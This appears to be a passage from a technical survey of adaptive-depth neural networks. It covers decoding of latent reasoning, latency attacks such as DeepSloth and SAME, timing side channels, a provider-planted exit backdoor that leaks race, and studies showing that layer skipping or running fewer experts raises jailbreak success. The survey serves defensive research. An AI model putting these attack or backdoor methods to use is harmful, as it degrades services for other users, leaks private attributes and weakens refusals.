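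On two tests of logical reasoning, the models almost always gave the same answer without any hidden vectors, so there was nothing useful to decode. On school arithmetic, the models needed the vectors. For example, the correct steps for finding the total time spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In one model, 30, 40 and 70 were the top or second choices at successive positions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions like this among the ten highest-scoring tokens at each position. They found one in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and in 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. As a control, they also searched for solutions to unrelated problems, which turned up in 2% to 8% of cases.

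The search looks for a correct solution that is given in advance, so it can't reveal an unexpected one. A second method starts from the decoded numbers, proposes a step that could have produced each, and then changes a number in the question to check whether the decoded result changes accordingly. In the best case, Coconut with GPT-2, this method confirmed a full solution for 67% of correct answers when each step had to pass all three checks, and for 93% when passing one was enough. Results were much worse for the Llama version of Coconut.

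Dilgren and Wiegreffe call their evidence correlational. Both methods also trained their models on written solutions, which may have led the models to store results in readable form. Looped models trained on ordinary text did not get this training.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, tested what decoded steps prove by training control models that lack the proposed mechanism. One control used learned filler tokens in place of hidden vectors and passed nothing from one filler to the next. Its decoded tokens matched the correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. Removing the extra positions reduced arithmetic accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7% in Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% in CODI, but only from 26.4% to 21.4% in the control. Intermediate results can therefore be decoded even from models that make little use of those positions.

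*Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) did both kinds of test on a looped model. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node cycle in random order, and the model has to report where it arrives after a given number of steps. From node 3, four steps might lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. After every layer, the researchers used probes, small classifiers trained to identify a particular node from the hidden state. When the model applied a four-layer block eight times, the probes found the nodes in order, at about one step per iteration. When it applied a larger block only four times, it made several steps in each iteration. In an ordinary transformer with 32 distinct layers that solved the same task, the probes found no nodes until layers 25 to 30, where all of them appeared almost at once.

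To check that the model uses these states, they copied the hidden states from a second prompt, with the same cycle but a different starting node, into the first run. In two of three trained models, copying them after the second iteration made the model finish the second prompt's walk every time. In the third model, they had to be copied after the sixth iteration. This is much better evidence than decoding alone, because changing the states changed the answer in the predicted way.

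The models have only a few million parameters and were trained on this one task. For each number of iterations, the logit lens tracked every step in only one trained model, whereas the probes succeeded in most. Sesodia and colleagues suggest that Lu and colleagues may have found less in Huginn partly because they trained no probes. They also suggest that Huginn's training, which varies the number of iterations, may not produce one step per iteration.

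A small looped model can need more iterations for harder questions without revealing its intermediate steps. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, trained a 30-million-parameter model to follow chains of invented facts. The correct answer first became the top choice at iteration 1 for one-link chains and, typically, at iteration 4 for ten-link chains. Reading each iteration through the output step never revealed the intermediate facts. The result comes from a single training recipe run by an independent researcher, and the hidden state may still contain the intermediate facts in a form this method doesn't detect.

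### Seeing, explaining and predicting a route

A person inspecting an adaptive model may want to see which parts ran for a given token, explain why they ran, or predict which parts will run for a new input. Each goal needs different evidence, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

The route a token takes through the model is easy to see, because the system has to choose it and can record each choice. With four possible depths, an exact record takes two bits per token, or 250 bytes for a 1,000-token answer. The record doesn't show what the model computed along that route.

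Decoding and copying hidden states help explain the computation. To explain the gate, Moosa and colleagues fitted a linear regression relating each answer token's depth in the dependency task to features of the problem. With the number of items held constant, the early variant's depth was related mostly to how many other items rely on the current one, a fixed property of the list. The online variant's depth was related slightly more strongly to that feature, and also to how far the search had progressed, such as how deep in the chain of dependencies it was. This makes sense because the online gate can read the partial result and the early gate can't. The regression shows only which features go together with depth. Showing that a feature causes greater depth would require changing that feature alone and measuring the depth again.

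Such experiments need care in looped models. Wang and Reid found that an edit to Ouro's hidden state has to be repeated in every remaining iteration, because each iteration tends to rebuild the original content. A researcher who removed a concept only once and saw no effect could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use it.

Prediction is possible on the artificial tasks. In arithmetic, Moosa and colleagues found a short formula for how many iterations the early variant spends on each token of the question. The expressions put the operator first, so (3 + 4) − (2 × 5) becomes "− + 3 4 × 2 5". For an operator that begins the second half of another operation, the formula is

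$$\hat c=4.088+0.625\,s+0.261\,d$$

where $s$ is the number of operations that the previous token completed and $d$ is the number of operations still open. When the model reaches "×", the sum 3 + 4 has just been completed and the subtraction is open, so the prediction is 4.088 + 0.625 + 0.261 = 4.97 iterations. The "+" begins the first half of the subtraction, and another line of the formula gives it 1.44. Altogether the formula accounts for about 63% of the variation in depth, but only for questions that the model answered correctly. For the dependency task, the regressions account for 73% of the variation in the early variant and 71% in the online one.

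The early variant also makes depth directly predictable, because running the first layer gives the number of iterations before the loop begins. The online variant's depth is known only by running the loop. The serving software of Schwethelm and colleagues decides one iteration ahead, which is not enough to estimate how much compute a new request will need.

No comparable formula exists for ordinary language. Even a perfect one would predict depth only for the tokens in the prompt, while most of the computation for a long answer goes to tokens the model hasn't written yet. Average computation may still be easy to forecast on ordinary questions, because depth hardly varies with difficulty. The online variant averaged between 4.00 and 4.11 iterations on all three versions of GSM-Symbolic, so the total depends mostly on the length of the answer. However, an input designed to keep the model from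 stopping could run deeper than that average.

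## Inputs made to cost more: the DeepSloth attack

A model with variable depth saves computation only on average, over the inputs people usually send. The 40-layer model in the earlier example averages 16 layers per token, but any token may need all 40, and an attacker can search for inputs that do. If every token needed all 40 layers, the server would do 2.5 times the expected work, and a machine sized for the average could handle only 40% of its planned traffic. If the attacker sent one token in ten, and each of those used all 40 layers, the average would rise to 18.4 layers, a 15% increase.

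The factor of 2.5 is also the most an attacker can gain this way, because the model has only 40 layers. The limit is lower for models that save less computation. For example, an attacker can slow an Ouro model that averages 2.5 of its four iterations by at most a factor of 1.6.

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this kind of attack. The usual defense against flooding a server is to limit the number and size of requests. A latency attack often gets past such limits because it makes an ordinary-looking request of normal size take much more computation.

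### DeepSloth on image networks

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, gave the first full demonstration of such an attack on multi-exit networks, which can stop at any of several intermediate classifiers. An earlier attack, ILFO, had targeted networks that skip layers. Hong and colleagues converted three standard image networks (VGG-16, ResNet-56 and MobileNet) into multi-exit networks with 14 to 27 exits. They also tested MSDNet, which was designed for early exit and had six exits. The networks classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

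Like CALM, multi-exit networks stop once an exit is confident enough. Older attacks alter an image imperceptibly so that a network misclassifies it, but they don't slow a multi-exit network down. One standard attack cut VGG-16's accuracy from 89% to 10% and made it exit earlier, because its early exits became confident in wrong answers. DeepSloth alters the image so that no exit becomes confident in any label.

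Hong and colleagues measured the effect with a score called efficacy, which is roughly the average share of computation that early exits save. It is 0 if no image exits early and close to 1 if nearly all exit at the start. They set the thresholds so that early exits lowered accuracy by at most 5% of the network's best.

| Network | Images | Efficacy, unaltered images | Efficacy, DeepSloth | Efficacy, one alteration reused on all images |
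|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSDNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| MobileNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.83 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| MSDNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| MobileNet | Tiny ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

When the attacker knew the network and altered each image separately, the savings fell by 90% to 100%. Accuracy also fell to between 2% and 17%, which an operator would probably notice. But a variant designed to preserve accuracy left VGG-16 with 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, down from 88%, and still reduced its efficacy to 0.02.

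Altering an image takes more computation than classifying it, so the attacker uses more computation than the attack adds for the victim. Reusing one alteration on every image avoids this problem, but it removed much less of the savings from early exits. The attack is more worthwhile when using a deeper exit harms the victim in other ways, such as by adding network delay. Hong and colleagues split MSDNet so that a small device ran the layers up to the first exit and sent the remaining images to a cloud server, a round trip of about 11 milliseconds. Without the attack, 5% of CIFAR-10 images and 67% of Tiny ImageNet images went to the cloud, and the average delays were 0.5 and 7.4 milliseconds, respectively. Under attack, nearly all images went to the cloud, and the average delay rose to about 11 milliseconds on both datasets.

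Hong and colleagues summarize this as a latency amplification of 1.5 to 5 times. As Gu and colleagues point out, that figure compares the added delay with the roughly 2 milliseconds the attacker spends on each image. Compared with the victim's normal delay, the slowdown is about 22 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 times on Tiny ImageNet. The delay under attack is 11 milliseconds on both datasets, and the CIFAR-10 factor is larger only because, without the attack, most of its images never left the device.

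### Unknown networks and adversarial training

An attacker rarely has the victim's parameters, so Hong and colleagues tested whether images altered to attack one network also worked on another, using CIFAR-10. Images made for MSDNet lowered VGG-16's efficacy from 0.77 to 0.63, but images made for VGG-16 barely affected MSDNet (0.89 to 0.87). Images made on a copy of VGG-16 trained on a tenth of the victim's training data reduced the victim's efficacy to 0.66, and a copy trained on half the data reduced it to 0.45. These attacks removed between 2% and 42% of the computational savings, while attacks that used the victim's parameters removed nearly all of them.

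The images also affected SkipNet, which has no exits and instead decides whether to skip each layer. The share of computation it saved fell from about 50% to 32%, and its accuracy fell from 94% to 37%. An attack built against one kind of adaptive network can therefore partly work on another.

The standard defense against altered images is adversarial training, which means training the network on such images with the correct labels. VGG-16 networks trained on ordinary adversarial images kept an efficacy of 0.32 to 0.33 under DeepSloth, compared with 0.01 without the defense. But they also saved less computation on unaltered images, where their efficacy fell from 0.77 to between 0.53 and 0.61 and their accuracy from 89% to 72%. Training on DeepSloth images instead gave an efficacy of 0.74 on unaltered images and 0.44 under attack, but made the network more vulnerable to some of the ordinary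 attacks. Training on both kinds of images lost most of the gain in efficacy.

### Text and vision transformers

Chen, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to text in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023), with an attack called SAME. They targeted DeeBERT, which stops when entropy is low, and PABEE, which stops when successive classifiers agree. SAME could change at most 10% of the words in a text. Across eight language tasks, it removed about 80% of the computational savings on average, and both stopping rules were about equally vulnerable.

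On film reviews, DeeBERT normally ran 2.40 times fewer layers than the full model, but only 1.10 times fewer under attack. The share of reviews that needed at least 11 of the 12 layers rose from 3% to 77%. In one example, misspelling "but" as "bujt", a typo a person can easily read past, delayed the exit, probably because the word marked the point where the review turned from criticism to praise. The word-level version of the attack also reduced accuracy from 90% to 64%. A DeeBERT built on RoBERTa, a model trained longer on more text, lost less of its speedup, which fell from 2.31 to 1.63.

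Texts made to slow one model removed 10% to 55% of another's savings. Adversarial training on examples from an ordinary text attack raised the average speedup under SAME from 1.18 to 1.58, and training on SAME's own examples raised it to about 1.78, compared with 2.25 without any attack. These speedups are calculated from layer counts, not measured times, and the models only classified text. Chen and colleagues leave text generation, where an attacker could also make the answer longer, to future work.

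Some vision transformers save computation by dropping parts of the image as they process it. Gu and colleagues describe two attacks on them. SlowFormer uses a patch covering as little as 2% of the image to push three such models towards their maximum computation. DeSparsify makes the models keep every part, which raises the number of operations by 44% to 100% without changing the prediction.

An ordinary expert layer does the same number of operations for every token, but an attack can still slow its response. RepetitionCurse, another attack in the survey, uses repetitive prompts to send all tokens to the same few experts. The chips that hold those experts fall behind while the others sit idle. On Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, the delay rose 3.06 times.

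### When a slower model becomes a slower service

Gu and colleagues argue that most papers report how much slower a model becomes, when what matters is whether the system that contains it fails. If the attacked part normally takes a share $f$ of the response time and becomes $A$ times slower, the whole response becomes slower by a factor of

$$A_{\text{total}}=1+f(A-1)$$

If the adaptive layers account for half the response time and an attack makes them take 2.4 times as long, the whole response takes 1.7 times as long. A service that can tolerate twice its normal response time still meets its deadline, but one that can tolerate only 1.5 times misses it.

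The calculation leaves out other users, whose requests may be slowed more than the attacker's own. The GateDrain attack targets systems in which a device answers the images it is confident about and sends the rest to a shared cloud model. Altered images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, which multiplied the cloud's work by 2.16 without adding requests. In a simulated service already running near capacity, the 99th-percentile wait for ordinary users grew by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how requests arrived.

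### What a cap prevents and what it leaves open

A hard cap limits computation even when an attack goes undetected. Attackers can adapt to detectors, and one attack on reasoning models in the survey got past three of them at least 98% of the time. A cap must also apply before the computation it is meant to limit. Gu and colleagues found that a common limit in object-detection software applies only after the computationally heavy step, so it restricts the number of results but not the work of producing them.

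Adaptive models already limit this attack, since no token can run more layers or iterations than the maximum. An attacker can only raise computation from the average to that maximum. Lowering the maximum narrows this gap, and a fixed budget enforced at run time, like the one Mixture-of-Depths uses in training, closes it. But these limits also reduce quality on legitimate inputs that need more computation. An operator who must meet deadlines under attack still has to buy enough machines for the maximum, so adaptive depth saves electricity when there is no attack but doesn't save hardware.

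A cap on depth also doesn't limit the number of tokens. Gu and colleagues report prompts that made open models generate 2 to 13 times as much text as usual. That factor is larger than the speedup most adaptive-depth models could lose, so the operator needs a limit on output length as well. Separate limits on each part of a system don't replace a limit on the total, because an attacker can stay just under every one.

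Other defenses try to remove the alteration or limit its effects. DefQ, designed against DeepSloth, compresses images to remove most of the alteration, and brought the early-exit rate back above 85% on three networks. It may not work against an attacker who takes the compression into account. When GateDrain's designers adapted their attack to twelve similar image-processing defenses, all twelve failed. Limiting how many uncertain images may go to the cloud worked better. During a flood of requests from fake accounts, the limit cut the 99th-percentile waiting time from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it also refused 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who hadn't logged in, compared with 2.8% before. Gu and colleagues found no defense shown to withstand an adaptive attacker across a whole system.

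### What the response time gives away

If computation depends on the input, so does the response time, and anyone who can time the response may learn something about the input. Akinsanya and Brennan (2024), in *Timing Channels in Adaptive Neural Networks*, tested this on six adaptive image networks. Their attacker is another customer of the same service, who can't read the victim's encrypted traffic but can time it. The attacker first sends labelled images to learn which response times go with which labels, then guesses the label of the victim's image from its response time alone. The table shows how often the guess was right, overall and for the most revealing group of response times.

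| Network | Images | Chance | Right, all images | Right, most revealing group | Share of images in that group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlockDrop (skips layers) | Ten kinds of object | 10% | 25.9% | 98.9% | 4.8% |
| RANet (stops early) | Skin moles, benign or malignant | 50% | 72.3% | 95.1% | 23.4% |
| Shallow-Deep Network (stops early) | Faces in three age groups | 33.3% | 43.2% | 94.3% | 5.4% |
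| AlexNet (not adaptive) | Skin moles, benign or malignant | 50% | 46.8% | 46.8% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, an improvement of 9.89 times over guessing, comes from BlockDrop, where the attacker's guesses were right 98.9% of the time but covered fewer than one image in twenty. The mole result matters more in practice. Benign moles were easier to classify, so the networks answered sooner, and a quick reply revealed the diagnosis for almost a quarter of the images. The leak persisted over the public internet at a distance of about 700 miles, where guesses for RANet's most revealing group were still right 86.5% of the time. The tests assume that the attacker shares a network with the victim and that the server handles requests one at a time. Batching requests would make the response times less revealing. In *FedLeaks*, a 2026 follow-up, Akinsanya and Brennan caution that not all adaptive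 networks are vulnerable.

A dishonest provider can create such a leak on purpose. Some cloud services run models inside protected hardware so that the provider can't see a customer's inputs or outputs, but the provider still supplies the model and can measure how long it takes to run. In *Weaponizing the Exit*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers to send inputs with a chosen property to one particular exit. A model sold for estimating age could then reveal a person's race. Across ten properties, 79% of the inputs the attack flagged had the property, and it flagged 71% of the inputs that had it. The models' accuracy fell by less than 1.3%, and their speed hardly changed in most cases, so a customer would have little reason to be suspicious.

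Equal running times don't remove the leak entirely. *GATEBLEED* (2025) describes an attack that times a later instruction on the processor's built-in accelerator, because that time depends on how recently the chip used the accelerator. In a small image network, the attack distinguished early exits from full runs almost perfectly, even though both took about the same time. On an early-exit transformer, it could also infer whether an example had been in the training data.

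The simplest protection against an observer who times only the replies is to hold every answer until the full model would have finished. *Auditing Membership Leakages of Multi-Exit Networks* (2022) notes that this hides the exit point completely but gives up the faster replies that early exit is for. It instead proposes a random delay for each answer, which keeps some of the speed.

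## Layer skipping and refusals: FlexiDepth and SafeDepth

Skipping layers can change which requests a model agrees to answer. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. If they test those refusals with every layer running, they are testing a different computation from the one a layer-skipping version performs. FlexiDepth and DiffSkip allow a direct comparison of a model with and without skipping, because both add layer skipping to a finished chat model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, without changing its parameters.

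### Adding routers to a finished model

Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, built FlexiDepth by attaching a router and an adapter to each of the last 16 of the model's 32 layers. The router turns a token's hidden state $x$ into a number $g$ between 0 and 1. If $g$ exceeds a fixed threshold $\tau$, the layer runs. Tokens therefore don't compete for places as they do under top-k routing. If $g$ is too low, the adapter $A$, a feed-forward network with a sixteenth of the usual inner width, replaces the layer. Leaving out the normalization steps, the new hidden state is

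$$x'=\begin{cases}h+g\,\mathrm{FFN}(h),\quad h=x+\mathrm{Attn}(x) & \text{if } g>\tau\\ x+(1-g)\,A(x) & \text{if } g\le\tau\end{cases}$$

A skipped layer still computes the token's key and value. Without these, the model kept only 84.3% of its original test performance, and without the adapters it kept only 28.1%.

Luo and colleagues trained the routers and adapters on Tulu-v2, a collection of general instructions and answers, with a penalty on the number of layers that each of the $T$ tokens uses:

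$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{\ell}g_t^{\ell}\Big)^2$$

Because the sum is squared, removing a layer lowers the squared term more for tokens that use many layers. If a token's gates add up to 15, removing one layer lowers the term by 29 (from 225 to 196), compared with only 9 if they add up to 5.

With 8 of 32 layers skipped, FlexiDepth kept 100.7% of the original performance, averaged over six tests. The average exceeds 100% because of a programming test, where the score rose from 29.9% to 34.1%. The other five tests average 98.0%, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.3% to 61.6%. Luo and colleagues also trained several versions and used, for each test, the one that skipped eight layers on it. A single version skipped 2.0 layers on HellaSwag and 10.4 on school mathematics.

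The depth also depended on what the model was writing. It used an average of 22.0 layers per token to copy a news paragraph, 28.7 to summarize it and 30.3 to continue it. In sums, the model used more layers for the digits after the equals sign than for the numbers before it, which it only had to copy.

*DiffSkip* (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025), by the same researchers, always runs attention and skips only feed-forward networks. Its router uses the change that attention has just made to the hidden state. In most layers of this Llama model, that change points in much the same direction as the feed-forward network's next change, so it helps predict whether the feed-forward network is worth running. With eight feed-forward networks skipped, DiffSkip kept 91.3% of the original performance, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 67.9% to 57.8%.

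Da and colleagues timed FlexiDepth and found that it slows down an ordinary generation loop. DiffSkip doesn't speed up generation either, because a mixed batch needs both the feed-forward network and the adapter, but it did read prompts about 6% faster on MMLU. Zheng and colleagues trained a FlexiDepth model with a weaker penalty. The model ran 89.2% of its layers but took 1.9% longer per token than when every layer was forced to run.

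### Harmful answers when layers are skipped

*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) tested both systems on WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals (jailbreaks). The unmodified Llama model gave harmful answers to 8.33% of the prompts, FlexiDepth to 41.67% and DiffSkip to 31.25%. These percentages correspond to 8, 40 and 30 of 96 prompts.

The increase from 8 to 40 is far too large to be chance. The DiffSkip figure is harder to interpret because 92% of the model's answers became repetitive and ran almost to the 1,024-token limit. The model wasn't working normally, so its rate is little evidence of how a working version would behave.

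Li and Harris also tested two systems that vary the length of written reasoning instead of the number of layers. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from 38.7% to 89.8% with ARM and from 1.6% to 21.3% with Plan-and-Budget. None of the four adaptive systems was as safe as its reference model, but the size of the loss depended heavily on the prompts. FlexiDepth answered only 5 of the 313 StrongREJECT requests harmfully, compared with 1 for the full model, so a test that used only direct requests would have missed most of the problem.

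To find out when skipping causes the damage, Li and Harris made FlexiDepth run the layers it would normally skip while it processed the prompt, while it generated the answer, or during both. XSTest, in the last column, contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Skipped layers restored | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmless requests refused, XSTest |
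|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.67% | 11.9% | 12.0% |
| While reading the prompt | 9.6% | 5.0% | 27.6% |
| While writing the answer | 36.4% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Throughout | 7.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |

Restoring layers on the prompt helped far more than restoring them on the answer. This is plausible because every token of the answer attends to the prompt, and the last prompt token determines whether the answer starts with an apology or with instructions. Restoring layers only on the prompt also made the model refuse more than a quarter of the harmless requests, so some of the gain came from a general tendency to refuse.

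The WildJailbreak column seems to mix two samples. The first figure, 41.67%, is consistent with a sample of 96 prompts, and the other three with 250 (24, 91 and 19 harmful answers). The comparison between 9.6% and 36.4% is therefore sound, but the drop from 41.67% to 36.4% may only reflect different prompts.

With every layer restored, FlexiDepth was about as safe as the original model on WildJailbreak. The loss of safety therefore comes from the skipped path rather than a lasting change to the model. But that path also contains an adapter trained on ordinary instructions, so this test can't separate the effect of removing a layer from the effect of the adapter that replaces it.

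Running more layers did not always make FlexiDepth safer. Li and Harris restored one layer at a time, again on WildJailbreak. Restoring layer 18 or layer 20 while the model processed the prompt reduced harmful answers from 50.0% to 21.9%. Restoring layer 23 reduced them only to 46.9%, and restoring layer 32 made no difference. Restoring layer 18 while the model generated the answer also made no difference. Li and Harris report that restoring some other layers increased the rate.

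These figures could have come from as few as 32 prompts (16, 7, 15 and 16 harmful answers), and the starting rate of 50.0% again differs from the 41.67% reported elsewhere. Li and Harris also tested 16 layers in three conditions each on the same prompts, so the best results probably look better than they would on new prompts. The contrast between layers is large enough to be credible, but their exact ranking is not reliable.

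The remaining diagnostic separates recognizing a harmful request from refusing it. Li and Harris trained a probe at each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the hidden state of the last prompt token. At layer 16, the probe scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 94.6% of the time. Yet of 200 harmful prompts, 62 were recognizable as harmful at layer 20 and still received a harmful answer.

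Running or skipping a single later layer could also change whether the model refused. Asked for a fake news report about a government disaster, the model refused when layer 21 ran on the prompt and wrote the report when it didn't. Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in 6 cases and left the refusal in place in 170. Restoring a layer turned one harmful answer into a refusal.

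Li and Harris also copied the layer-16 state of a prompt about exploiting security flaws into a prompt about repairing them. The model then opened with something like a refusal but went on to discuss repairs. Copying in a random state of the same size did not have this effect. This is one example, but it agrees with the other evidence that a refusal signal can exist separately from the content of the request.

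### How SafeDepth trains its router

Li and Harris designed SafeDepth to choose routes for safety as well as speed. It keeps the Llama parameters frozen, allows skipping in all 32 layers, and gives the router three inputs: the hidden state, the layer number, and whether the token belongs to the prompt or the answer. Before training the router, they train each adapter to imitate the output of the layer it will replace.

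The first training stage is similar to FlexiDepth's. The router and adapters train together on Tulu-v2 to predict the next token, match the full model's probabilities and run few layers. Nothing in this stage rewards refusing harmful requests.

The second stage changes only the router, using school mathematics questions and WildJailbreak's training prompts. If the model answers a harmful request, the training system must find which of thousands of routing decisions to change. It first reverses the decisions at one layer for all the prompt tokens and generates a complete new answer. A reversal can restore a layer or skip one. If the new answer is safe, the system returns to the original route and reverses that layer's decisions one token at a time. If no single reversal is enough, it tries small groups.

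The router then learns to prefer the changes that worked. For request $i$, $C_i$ contains all the changes tried, $P_i$ the successful ones, and $S_i(G)$ is the router's score for change $G$:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\sum_{G\in P_i}e^{S_i(G)}}{\sum_{G\in C_i}e^{S_i(G)}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose the system tried four changes, one worked, and the router scored all four equally. The fraction is 1/4 and the loss is 1.39. If training raises the score of the successful change by 2, the fraction becomes 0.71 and the loss 0.34. The control term preserves routes that already give safe and useful answers. After each update, the system generates new answers and repeats the search, because changing a route also changes the hidden states that later decisions depend on. The search takes place only in training, and at run time the router picks the route directly.

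### SafeDepth's results and their limits

The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for the first five tests and the percentage of harmless requests refused for the last two. The number of prompts shown is the one consistent with the reported percentages.

| Test | Prompts | Full depth | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip | SafeDepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 96 | 8.33 | 41.67 | 31.25 | 30.21 |
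| HarmBench | 159 | 3.77 | 11.95 | 11.95 | 5.72 |
| HarmBench-HJ (jailbreaks written by people) | 1,600 | 9.00 | 55.44 | 45.56 | 25.25 |
| JailbreakBench attacks | 200 | 4.50 | 41.00 | 34.50 | 21.00 |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 2.24 | 0.92 |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | 128 | 21.88 | 5.47 | 7.81 | 8.59 |
| XSTest requests refused | 250 | 4.40 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 4.00 |

SafeDepth's strongest result is on HarmBench-HJ, where the rate of harmful answers fell from 55.44% to 25.25%. The benchmark has enough prompts that this drop is unlikely to be due to chance. But SafeDepth still gives almost three times as many harmful answers there as the full model. On WildJailbreak the gap is wider, 30.21% against 8.33%, even though SafeDepth's safety training used prompts from the same collection.

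On WildJailbreak, SafeDepth gave harmful answers to 11 fewer of the 96 prompts than FlexiDepth did. If the prompts are a random sample, the 95% intervals for the rate of harmful answers are 4% to 16% for the full model, 32% to 52% for FlexiDepth and 22% to 40% for SafeDepth. The intervals for FlexiDepth and SafeDepth overlap, so this test alone isn't enough to show that SafeDepth is safer. SafeDepth also differs from DiffSkip by only one prompt. Two of the percentages reported for SafeDepth don't match a whole number of prompts. Nine harmful answers out of 159 would be 5.66%, not 5.72%, and three out of 313 would be 0.96%, not 0.92%. These small discrepancies suggest reporting errors.

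The evidence that the second training stage caused the improvement has a similar weakness. Li and Harris report 46.80% harmful answers on WildJailbreak without that stage and 30.21% with it, but the first figure appears to come from 250 prompts and the second from 96. The effect on XSTest is clearer, because refusals fell from 15.2% to 4.0% on the same 250 requests.

All the rates in the table also depend on one automatic judge, WildGuard, a model trained to classify answers. Li and Harris used a second automatic judge in some diagnostics, but no human labels.

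The full model gave few harmful answers on WildJailbreak, but it also refused 21.88% of the harmless requests there (28 of 128), against 5.47% for FlexiDepth (7 of 128). FlexiDepth is therefore partly more willing to answer any prompt worded like these. That can't be the whole explanation, because its rate of harmful answers was 33 points higher than with the full model, while its rate of refusing harmless requests was only 16 points lower. If harmful and harmless requests count equally, the full model handled 84.9% of them appropriately, SafeDepth 80.6% and FlexiDepth 76.4%. On XSTest, FlexiDepth refused more harmless requests than the full model, so it did not simply become more permissive.

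SafeDepth's savings also depend on what it is compared with. On WildJailbreak, it performed 24.5% fewer operations than FlexiDepth but 35% more than the full model. The difference comes from answer length, because refusals are short. The full model's answers averaged 123 tokens, compared with 252 for SafeDepth and 358 for FlexiDepth. On school mathematics, SafeDepth performed 29.7% fewer operations than the full model, but its accuracy fell from 70.4% to 66.6%. On MMLU, its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 58.8%, a larger loss than FlexiDepth's in the same comparison.

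### Refusals in mixture-of-experts models

Several teams have also asked whether refusals in mixture-of-experts models depend on a small number of experts. *SAFEx* (2025) describes a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B in which switching off 12 of the model's 6,144 experts lowered the refusal rate by 22%.

The method looks for experts that run often on harmful requests. It classifies those that also run often on jailbroken versions of the requests as detecting harm, and those that no longer do as controlling refusal. This resembles Li and Harris's division between recognizing and refusing. Because a jailbreak also changes the wording of the prompt, how often an expert runs is only indirect evidence of its role, and switching the expert off gives better evidence.

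In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model ordinary safety training changes to make it refuse. They trained all the parameters of OLMoE, an open model, to refuse jailbroken requests. The share of harmless responses to one attack rose from 0.47 to 0.99. When they made the trained model use the original model's choice of experts while reading the prompt, the share fell to 0.61. With two other attacks, it fell from 1.00 to about 0.55. Much of the improvement therefore came from teaching the routers to send such prompts to different experts, without fixing the experts that had produced the harmful answers.

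Their alternative, RASA, finds the experts that run more often on successful jailbreaks than on refused versions of the same requests, and trains only those experts while the routes stay fixed. It then trains the routers to treat both versions alike. RASA's scores stayed between 0.94 and 0.96 when the original routes were restored. Undoing the changes to the selected experts, which make up 10% to 15% of each layer, reduced the score from 1.00 to 0.31, while doing the same to an equal number of random experts left it at 0.92.

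That test shows which parts of the model produce refusals after RASA, but the same parts may not have produced them in the original model. The scores come mostly from one automatic judge, GPT-4o-mini. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 5% to as much as 24% in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

The closest parallel to FlexiDepth is a serving method that runs fewer experts to save time. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, ran about two thirds of the usual experts on 472 harmful requests, with a jailbreak that forbids apologies and warnings:

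| Model | Experts run per token | Harmful answers, all experts | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 46.6% | +18.4 |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 24.2% | +9.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 43.6% | +6.6 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 41.7% | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 6.6% | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 8 | 10.0% | −4.2 |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 86.9% | −5.3 |

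MMLU accuracy fell by at most 1.8 points, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the increases. Qwen1.5-MoE showed no net change on requests without a jailbreak.

This evidence is stronger than Li and Harris's. Potraghloo and colleagues compared each model with itself on the same prompts and reran the unmodified models to measure random variation, which never exceeded 2.75 points. Two people labelled 587 answers without knowing which version had written them. For Qwen1.5-MoE, the labellers found an increase of 13.6 points in clearly harmful answers. The automatic judge found 18.4, but it had counted most partial answers as harmful. Li and Harris's rates may be too high for the same reason, though this would affect all the models they compared.

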